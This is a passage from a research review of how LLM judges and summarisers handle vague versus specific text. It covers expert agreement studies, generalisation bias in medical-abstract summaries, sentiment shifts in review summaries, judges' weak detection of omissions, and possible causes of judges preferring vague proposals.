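Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness largely explains the experts' choices. They cite how often those choices matched the judges' narrowness verdicts, which was in 72% and 76% of pairs for the first expert and 46% and 50% for the second. But the experts mostly chose the reference, and the judges mostly called the reference less narrow. Those tendencies alone would produce matches in roughly 66% and 71% of pairs for the first expert and 48% and 53% for the second. The match rates therefore add little to the reasons the experts gave.

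The researchers then removed some of the constraints from the question-writing prompt and gave it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its questions became as broad as the references, with the narrowness score falling from 1.00 to 0.47. Gemini also rated its own new questions lower, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46. The new prompt may have made the questions worse in other ways too. In another 50 comparisons, the two experts still preferred the reference in 31 and 28 cases, so making the questions broader was not enough to change their preference.

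### Whether judges like breadth

Here, model judges favoured questions that experts found too narrow, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that judges favour breadth. By contrast, in the vagueness test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judges chose broad, shallow answers more often than experts did. Jiang also thought that the judge in HindSight overrated grand frameworks.

The experts' preferences also depend on the type of text. A plan has to specify particular steps, so an expert may prefer one that covers less ground in more detail. A research question comes before any plan, and a good one may leave room for several. An expert could therefore favour precise plans and broad questions without being inconsistent.

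A broad question isn't necessarily vague. "What makes these methods fail?" covers more than a question about one dataset, but a reader could still tell whether a paper had answered it. The study is therefore evidence against a general preference for breadth, but weaker evidence about vagueness, because the researchers did not compare any question with a less precise version of itself.

### Judges that agree with experts as well as experts agree

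*IdeaScientist* gives a more favourable picture of LLM judges. Two experts and several LLM judges scored 50 research proposals, written by nine AI systems, on qualities that included clarity, specificity, soundness and impact. The two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The researchers conclude that LLM judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

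The two figures are not quite comparable, because the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's ratings. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third expert of the same kind would correlate with their average at 0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2), or about 0.63. The judges' correlation is slightly lower. But with only 50 proposals, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

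A judge can correlate well with experts and still be biased. Suppose experts give five concrete plans 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and five vague plans 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A judge gives the concrete plans the same scores but adds two points to every vague one. Its scores no longer include the experts' penalty for vagueness, yet their correlation with the experts' scores is 0.82, well above any correlation in *IdeaScientist*.

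A panel of experts can average out some of its members' errors, such as when one is too harsh on theory and another is too harsh on small datasets. A model that overrates vague plans will do so every time, so averaging ten of its ratings won't remove the bias. If a funder uses that model to judge 10,000 applications, the bias will favor vague plans across the whole pool.

Experts and model judges may also share a bias, which would raise the correlation between their ratings. For example, both may give too much credit to polished writing. Detecting a shared bias would require a standard other than expert ratings, such as what happened when people carried out the plans.

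The proposals in *IdeaScientist* were also a poor test of vagueness. Every system had to follow the same template, which called for details of the method, an evaluation plan and predictions that an experiment could refute. Even a badly completed template could hardly resemble the framework proposal. Judges and experts might have agreed less if the set had included such proposals.

### Similar scores for different reasons

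A judge may also match experts' overall scores while using different criteria. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) analysed how 72 people with degrees in science or engineering rated students' solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. They scored each solution for originality, and then for how uncommon, how remote from everyday ideas and how clever it was. About half the raters first saw three example solutions with scores.

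The researchers compared these originality scores with a reference score based on ratings from at least three trained engineers. The human raters' scores had a correlation with the reference of 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. Scores from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, correlated more strongly, at 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and 0.74 and 0.76 with them.

The models distinguished between the qualities less well than human raters did. Correlations among the four scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 for human raters and were higher for the models. When the models were given examples, some correlations with originality reached 0.99, so high that a separate score for cleverness adds almost no information. If the same happened with a prompt that asked for novelty, feasibility and specificity, an idea that sounded novel might also get a high mark for specificity. Laverghetta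 and colleagues did not include specificity, and both models are now old, so this possibility still needs testing.

In their explanations, human raters who had seen no examples made more comparisons with other ideas, which the researchers take as a sign that they were recalling solutions they already knew. The examples also changed the criteria associated with originality, making remoteness less important.

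These models rated most solutions 2 out of 5 and rarely gave a 5. LLM ratings therefore don't always cluster in the upper middle of the scale, and the leniency seen in the survey of scientists may depend on the task and the prompt.

For *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity. On average, the models considered 17 important. Nearly all the top-rated standards concerned novelty, and only a few concerned usefulness or concreteness. This is consistent with the possibility that a model might rate a new-sounding idea highly even if it lacks detail, but the criteria a model reports may not be the ones it uses when scoring.

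Lyu and colleagues also compared actual ratings of 1,103 ideas, mostly solutions to workplace and environmental problems. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the average rating of three trained evaluators. GPT-4.1 mini, which had one of the broadest sets of criteria, reached 0.52, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had one of the narrowest, reached 0.41. The study covered only six models, so other differences between them could explain this pattern. The researchers did not vary the specificity of the ideas. The clearest difference they found was that information about a product's market and reputation changed people's ratings but hardly affected the models', and ignoring a famous brand name is not obviously a fault.

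### Experts disagree about specificity too

Experts sometimes treat specificity as a condition that an idea has to meet before anyone considers its other merits. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had 27 experts assess 307 product ideas that AI systems had based on patents. The experts scored specificity first, on this scale:

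1. The text is not coherent language.
2. The text is readable, but it barely conveys the idea.
3. The reader can imagine one or more concrete products.
4. The reader can clearly imagine a single concrete product.

Experts rated an idea's technical validity, novelty and market only if it scored at least a 3 for specificity, so a vague idea couldn't make up for its vagueness by promising a huge market. An LLM judge that scores every quality and averages the results has no such safeguard, although a developer could easily add one.

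The experts often disagreed with one another about the scores. Hirota and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For specificity, alpha was 0.06 among the experts in language processing and 0.04 among those in materials chemistry. If most ideas scored 3 or 4, alpha could be low even though the experts often gave the same score. Still, a model's specificity rating that differs from one expert's may well match another's.

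The researchers found more agreement when they looked only at which ideas each expert placed in the top half. This suggests that the experts partly agreed on which ideas were better but differed in how strictly they scored. The difference in agreement is hard to interpret, however, because the top-half measure does not correct for chance. It divides the number of ideas that both experts chose by the number that either chose, so two random halves would score about 0.33.

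A judge can learn an individual expert's standards to some extent. Hirota and colleagues gave judges nine earlier scores, either from the expert they were meant to match or from other experts. With the expert's own scores, the judge placed 64% of the expert's top half for specificity in its own top half. With other experts' scores, it placed 59% there, and random choice would give 50%. One expert gave an idea for customising medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because similar uses already existed. The judge with that expert's scores also gave it 2, but the judge with a mixture of scores gave it 4.

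Experts agreed much more on specificity when they compared two proposals. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer science researchers. Each researcher read two AI-written proposals based on the same earlier papers and chose the better one on specificity, novelty, feasibility, significance and overall quality. Alpha for specificity was 0.60, about the same as for the other criteria. The experts gave the same verdict 55.9% of the time. Alpha was higher than this rate, which suggests that many of their disagreements were between a win and a tie.

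Chen and colleagues also tested 14 LLM judges on these comparisons. The best matched the experts' preferences on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and most scored below 70% across the criteria. The judges had particular trouble with feasibility, which the researchers attribute to plans that look plausible but have weak methods.

The two studies differ in field and type of idea, so the comparison format may not be the only reason for the better agreement on specificity. But the format does avoid one source of disagreement, because two experts can agree that one proposal is more specific without agreeing on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

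## What summaries keep and what they make broader

Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the ten models they tested made the conclusions of medical abstracts broader when summarising them. However, they counted even a change from past to present tense as broadening, so some of the changes are slight. In a later study, ChatGPT-5 chose a generic statement with no qualifiers as the best wording for a finding about half the time, while people and DeepSeek rarely did. LLM judges that check summaries are much better at detecting added or altered content than missing content.

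### Leaving out a detail

Someone who reads only the summary can't see which details the model left out, so they accept its decision without knowing about it.

*OmitEHR* (2026) is a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records. It assesses separately whether a clinician would include a sentence's content in a summary (its salience) and whether the summary covers that content. The method learns salience from past summaries by clinicians, and rates coverage as absent, indirect or direct.

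A detail may be missing from a summary because the model gave it little weight, or because the model lost it while condensing the text. Only the first is a judgement about the detail's worth, but the summary looks the same in both cases.

### From a quantified finding to a generic

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The LLaMA 3.3 70B model summarised the trial's conclusion by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. This is what changed:

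| | Trial's conclusion | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Result | Better than a placebo | "Effective" |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |
| Safety | Not mentioned | "Safe" |
| Tense | Past | Present |

The summary is broader than the conclusion and also harder to refute. Suppose a second trial finds no benefit after two years. The original conclusion would still hold, because it covers only 26 weeks. The generic might hold too, but only because the number of exceptions it allows is unspecified. Peters and Chin-Yee make the same point with "children like sweets", which could refer to some, most or all children. A generic can therefore be vague as well as general, unlike the earlier claim about the squares of odd numbers.

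### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*. They also used 100 full medical articles. Four older models summarised all 200 abstracts, and six models that were new in March 2025 summarised the medical ones. Altogether the models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

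The researchers coded a text as generalised if its statements of results included at least one of the following:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a generalisation in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a treatment

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. These are the shares for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

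| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

In the table, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contain a generalised conclusion, about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain one, but 39 is an odds ratio. They found no significant difference from the abstracts for any Claude model, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was double the abstracts' (p = 0.064).

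Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, this trend comes mostly from ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, while DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 had slightly lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

The older models did almost all their broadening on the medical abstracts, since the general science abstracts left little to broaden. The published totals imply that 88 of the 100 general science abstracts were already generalised. Among the models' summaries of them, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's were generalised, 88 of GPT-3.5's, 86 of Claude 2's and 83 of LLaMA 2's.

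AI researchers also broaden their findings when they summarise them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation papers turn a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI in general.

### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate of generalised conclusions fell from 31% to 24%.

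Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. The instruction could also have led models to report more results, giving them more chances to generalise, since one generalised statement is enough for a whole summary to count as generalised. Measuring the share of statements that are generalised would avoid this problem.

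The prompt also did not tell the models which details to keep. Asking them to preserve doses, durations and patient groups might work better. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 did reduce the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

### Human summaries of the same articles

All 100 full articles had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other experts. These summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

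The odds ratios behind the average vary widely. Calculated from the paper's coefficients, they are about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison excludes the Claude models, which stayed closest to the original abstracts. The human standard was also demanding. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate and might generalise more often than these experts did.

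### Objections to the coding

The most obvious objection is that a change of tense is enough to make a summary count as broader. In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, and the researchers assessing the summary counted this as an overgeneralisation.

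Tense appears to determine the main result for the older models. For these models, the paper lists how many summaries were generalised when the abstract was not, and how many changed from past to present tense. The two numbers are identical for every model and prompt. With the simple prompt, for example, both are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 for Claude 2. This is probably because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too, so the measure in effect counts summaries that introduce a present-tense result.

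The separate count of generics has a similar problem. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the patient group. Peters and Chin-Yee still counted it as a shift to a generic. They selected their printed examples at random, so mild cases like these are probably common.

Some of the shifts to recommendations are small as well. One abstract said its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors and patients should consider the diet, which is barely broader.

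Wording also can't show whether a claim goes beyond the evidence. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that confident language doesn't by itself mean a claim is overstated. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but they used the original text as their standard because someone who asks for a summary presumably wants the scope of the original.

These objections weaken the percentages more than they do the comparison between models, since the same rules applied to every model. They don't affect cases like dulaglutide, where the summary left out the dose and duration. Counting such omissions would be a better measure of lost specificity. Newer models have replaced all ten in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated it on them.

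### How people and models rate generics

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and biomedicine in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw every finding in one of the three wordings. They rated how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use it or read more about it (its "impact").

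The 432 participants included 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Across all groups, past-tense findings scored 0.36 points lower than generics for generalisability on a five-point scale. This modest effect gives some support to counting tense. Past-tense findings also scored 0.05 points higher for credibility.

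The groups differed more in how they rated the generics themselves. These are the differences from laypeople's ratings, in points:

| | Generalisability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Laypeople were less cautious than experts in the relevant fields, and the models were less cautious still. But the models rated nearly all the wordings higher than laypeople did, so this shows a general tendency to rate highly more than a particular preference for generics. The gap between models and laypeople on credibility was about the same for past-tense findings as for generics. On generalisability, the gap was larger for past-tense findings, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek.

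Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate their credibility. The ratings give this little support. If a model rates the past-tense version just as highly, its high rating of the generic doesn't explain why it would replace one with the other. The high ratings may also be partly justified, since DeepSeek often cited related findings or a scientific consensus in its explanations.

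### Choosing the best wording

A final question in the same study gives more direct evidence of a preference. It described a treatment, "XYZ", with a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, and asked which of four wordings would best communicate the result. These are the shares among those who gave an answer:

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |
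| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Many people criticised the bare generic as overconfident. ChatGPT-5 often chose it for being confident and direct, and wrote in one response that hedging "can dilute the message" for non-expert readers.

DeepSeek did not show the same preference as ChatGPT-5, so the result can't be extended to language models in general. It is also based on a single question about an imaginary treatment, and 50 answers from one model are repeated samples of the same system, unlike answers from 50 people. The question was about what to write, so it is more relevant to summaries than to judging other people's texts.

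The answers also show a problem with the earlier coding by Peters and Chin-Yee, who counted present-tense claims as generalised even when they contained "suggests" or "may". If a model turned a past-tense result into "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", they would count it as an overgeneralisation, even though most people preferred that wording.

### Reviews that change their tone

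A summary can also change how positive a text sounds. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and the sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases. Sentiment is different from specificity, since a precise review can be positive or negative, but the study is relevant here because it also tested whether such changes affect decisions.

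Seventy people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

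This experiment can't show how a typical summary affects buyers. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that they used only summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

Models don't seem to make reviews more positive in general. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of each change for 1,000 Amazon reviews. Adding these up produces the following totals:

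| Model | Became more positive | Became more negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For every model, about two-thirds or more of the changes were from positive or negative to neutral. The summaries mostly flattened the reviewers' opinions.

Some of the recorded changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini classified the reviews and summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If errors in the two labels were independent, about 15% of review–summary pairs would have at least one wrong label, which is close to the total rate of change for three of the four models. The errors probably overlap, since both texts describe the same product, but the true rate of change could still be well below the published one.

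One printed example shows how uncertain the labels can be. A customer praised a tablet at length, then complained about its 8 GB of storage and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the customisation, the apps, the return and the 8 GB, which was the most important number in the review. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change, though a reader might well consider the summary fair.

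A peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so it couldn't show whether models alter reviews more than people would. Alessa and colleagues agreed, but replied that models are used at a scale where people couldn't write the summaries.

Buyers may also be less easily swayed by a summary when they can see the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people both an AI summary and customer reviews of four Amazon products. Some summaries were altered to reverse their tone. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people's opinions were closer to the reviews, but summaries had more influence when people read them first. Negative summaries also had more influence than positive ones.

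### Details and caveats that disappear

Few researchers have counted how many details models drop, and the available evidence is mostly about style. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares models' summaries of novels with people's. The models' summaries had fewer named entities, such as character names, per hundred words. The difference was significant mainly when a model had only the title and had to rely on memory. Models included more names when they had the full text, so part of the loss may come from gaps in the model's memory of the book.

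*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries had richer noun phrases than model summaries, even though the models did not compress their sources more. A qualifier is often part of a noun phrase, as in "adults with obesity who had surgery", so the models may have dropped conditions. They may also have put the same conditions in separate sentences, and these two possibilities can't be distinguished by counting noun phrases.

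Expressions of uncertainty can weaken gradually when models paraphrase a text repeatedly, as *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found with chest X-ray reports. A standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed high throughout, so a developer who relied on it could miss the change. The X-ray reports had 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, about three times as many as the study's other texts, which gave the models more to weaken.

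Hedges have also become rarer in machine learning abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that their frequency has fallen 22.8% since language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" has barely changed. The researchers consider this consistent with models removing caution from the text, but a trend across papers can't establish the cause. Losing hedges also does not make an abstract less specific.

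### Whether judges notice what is missing

An LLM judge could in principle catch these losses by comparing the summary with its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on AI-written clinical notes, pairing each faulty note with a correct version. Some faulty notes had added or altered content, and others were missing a fact. A score of 0.5 means the judge told the two versions apart no better than a coin flip would.

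Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.792 and 0.944 on added or altered content, but only between 0.500 and 0.634 on omissions. The lowest score came from a judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was faithful to its source. The best judge also checked for completeness, gave a numerical score and took eight samples.

Even that judge was more reliable at some omissions than others:

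| What was missing | Score of the best judge |
|---|---|
| A critical fact | 0.683 |
| A supporting fact | 0.586 |
| A peripheral fact | 0.568 |
| Any fact, removed completely | 0.690 |
| Any fact, with a fragment left | 0.607 |
| Any fact, removed in one place but restated elsewhere | 0.526 |

The last row is a harder test than the others because the note still contains the fact. The researchers deliberately included only a few of these cases.

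A judge that checks only for faithfulness can rate vague summaries higher even if it has no bias towards vagueness itself. A summary that leaves out the dose of dulaglutide, for example, can't get the dose wrong. If the judge deducts points for errors but not for omissions, extra detail can only lower the score.

Models have also had trouble with a much simpler version of the task. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. They did poorly, even though a simple comparison of the two texts would have found every deletion. Newer models may do better. The researchers expected subtler omissions, such as missing evidence, to be harder to detect.

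*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a method that changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. This avoids asking a judge to spot the gap. For the dulaglutide trial, the method might replace 26 weeks with 12 or 40. A summary that mentions 26 weeks should become much less likely, while one that omits the duration should hardly change. The method uses several replacements for each fact so that the result depends less on any one of them.

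## Why a judge might favour the vague description

A judge might favour a vague description for several reasons. It may have learned the preference from human raters, or it may deduct points for faults that only specific claims can have. It may fill gaps in the description with a good plan, or give credit for large promises without accounting for how likely they are to come true. Or it may rely on wording because it can't check anything else. None of these explanations has been established, and there are results against each of them. Psychologists have found similar tendencies in people, but mostly in experiments that varied something other than vagueness.

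The worked sums in this section use invented numbers to illustrate the explanations. They are not measurements of any model.

### Preferences learned from human raters

Suppose the people who compare responses for a preference dataset are short of time and slightly prefer answers that read well and cover a lot. A reward model trained to predict their choices may rely on breadth more than they did, because breadth is easier to recognise than accuracy. If developers then use the reward model's scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot may have the same preference when used as a judge.

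If this account is right, raters will have chosen vague answers more often than concrete ones in the training data. A model should also favour vague text more after preference training than before.

Human raters seem to overlook more errors when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate language models' answers for overall quality and another mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors much less. The researchers then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, by about 22 percentage points for assertive answers, 16 for ordinary ones and 5 for cautious ones. Assertive answers aren't necessarily vague,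 but people who overlook errors in confident prose may also overlook a lack of content.

A weak pattern in the training data can also lead a reward model to make a clear mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a Skywork pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on that data scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of test pairs, while human readers preferred it in 20.9%.

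The same explanation doesn't work for vagueness, because the raters rarely chose responses that GPT-4o labelled as vague. Unless those labels are badly wrong, a model couldn't have learned a preference for vagueness directly from this data. It could still have learned to favour some vague answers indirectly. When only one response used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and a model that learned to prefer lists would tend to pick a vague answer written as a list.

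Training can reverse a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and varied the length of the correct one. An older model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose it when it was long. The drop in vagueness bias after Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models fits this pattern. However, the fact that training can remove a preference doesn't show that training created it.

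Fein and colleagues also describe a method that could test how simple the preference is. To correct for length, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector p. They then replaced each set of activations h with h − (p·h)p, which removes whatever lies along that direction, and computed the score as usual. The method reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It worked less well for flattery and for preferences about the writing style of particular language models, which seem more complicated. If removing a single "vague minus concrete" direction stopped a reward model from favouring vague answers, the model was probably relying on a simple learned cue.

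### Deducting points for specific claims

A judge that looks for faults will find more of them in a text that makes more claims. Suppose two proposals both start with 8 points out of 10. The concrete one makes five checkable claims, each with a 30% chance of a one-point deduction. It loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points on average and ends with 6.5. The vague one makes no checkable claims and keeps its 8 points. If the deductions are independent, the concrete proposal has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of keeping all 8.

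The disadvantage depends on the judge giving no credit for claims that hold up. On average, 3.5 of the five claims hold up, so awarding about 0.43 points for each correct one would cancel the expected loss.

If this account is right, scores should fall steadily as the writer adds claims, even correct ones, and judges should favour vague text more when they are instructed to look for flaws.

The best support comes from Li and Chen's literature search, which helped the judge find more faults, mostly in the more precise claims.

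Other results suggest that most judges don't look hard for faults. The average model in *SoundnessBench* approved most flawed plans unless told to be strict, so a 30% chance of a deduction for each claim may be much too high. Reward models also showed the bias, and they output a number without listing any faults. They could have learned the bias from human raters, but the raters' choices in the training data show little sign of it.

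A result from Hosking and colleagues also counts against simple fault-finding as the explanation, at least in people. When told to be cautious, the models wrote shorter answers with fewer factual claims, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers. Crowdworkers nevertheless reported more errors in the cautious answers, so making fewer claims didn't stop people from finding fault with answers that sounded unsure.

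The crowdworkers may have formed an overall impression first and then assumed errors to match. In another part of the study, the researchers showed them some answers next to the wrong question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions explained that a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. If a judge works the same way, the faults it lists may result from its preference rather than cause it.

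Reward models also give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues compared answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, although a judge that deducts points for errors should deduct fewer from a wrong answer that expresses doubt. Hedging correct answers also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Any advantage a vague proposal has therefore probably doesn't come from sounding tentative.

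### Imagining the best version

A judge scoring a plan with missing details has to assume something about those details. A language model has been trained on many sensible research plans, so it may fill the gaps with sensible choices and score the completed plan.

Suppose a vague proposal could describe any of three projects, which would deserve 9, 3 and 2 points. A concrete proposal deserves 6. If the three projects are equally likely, the vague proposal is worth their mean, 4.7, and the concrete one should rank higher. A judge that imagines the best of the three projects gives the vague proposal 9 and ranks it first.

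The vague proposal deserves to win only if the best project is likely enough. If that project has probability p and the other two share the rest equally, the expected value is 9p + 2.5(1 − p), which exceeds 6 when p is above about 54%. In practice, p may be lower than one in three, because an applicant who had the best project in mind would have a good reason to describe it.

If judges read proposals this way, vague descriptions should gain most when the projects they could refer to differ widely in quality. The advantage should shrink if the judge has to write out several of these projects and score each one before scoring the proposal.

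Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study read plans charitably, but they assumed good results and did not invent a missing method. Ji and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Their best judge usually scored the more substantive version of an idea higher, which would be unlikely if it routinely supplied the missing substance itself. Another judge almost never scored that version higher, so charitable reading might be limited to some models.

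People also fill vague descriptions with details of their own. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer describes giving a personality test to 39 of his psychology students. A week later, he gave each student a typed sketch of their personality. The sketches were identical, with 13 statements taken largely from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

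Students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the mean calculated from the published counts is about 4.3. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Almost anyone can remember being self-critical, and that memory makes a general statement feel personal.

Forer's study is only a limited parallel to judging proposals. Most of his statements probably were true of most students, and a judge has no personal memories to compare with a project's description. Forer also didn't give anyone a more specific sketch, so the study doesn't show that people prefer vague descriptions to precise ones.

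The most critical student in Forer's study accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but rated the personality test itself 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of individual statements. A developer could apply this to an LLM judge by having it score each part of a proposal separately, so that a good general impression can't make up for a missing method.

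### Taking scope for importance

A judge may also weigh the size of a promised effect and ignore the chance of achieving it. Suppose a framework has a 2% chance of working and would prevent 50% of a model's reasoning errors if it did, while a classifier has a 60% chance of working and would prevent 5%. The expected reduction in errors is 1% for the framework (0.02 × 50%) and 3% for the classifier (0.6 × 5%). A judge that compares only the promised reductions, 50% and 5%, would still favour the framework.

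Strictly speaking, this would be a bias towards ambition. A detailed plan to prevent half of all errors should benefit just as much as a vague one. Vague proposals would gain only because writers find it easier to promise a lot when they don't have to explain how. If this explanation is right, a higher promised effect should raise the score even if nothing else changes, and asking the judge for a probability of success should reduce the advantage.

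This explanation fits poorly with the results from model judges. The judge in *HINDSIGHT* predicted more impact from the ungrounded ideas but didn't rate them higher overall, which looks more like discounting the impact for the odds than ignoring the odds. The judges in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study preferred narrow questions. The texts in Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness test were answers about existing research, so they contained no promised effects.

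There is more evidence of this preference in people. Huang, Joshi and colleagues (2020) found in three studies that women tend to describe their start-ups in more concrete language than men do, and that abstract speech affects how investors perceive a venture. They suggest that this difference may contribute to women's disadvantage in raising money, which implies that abstract descriptions help. But abstract language isn't always vague. Founders who talk about their company's purpose may be telling investors how large it could become, which investors reasonably want to know.

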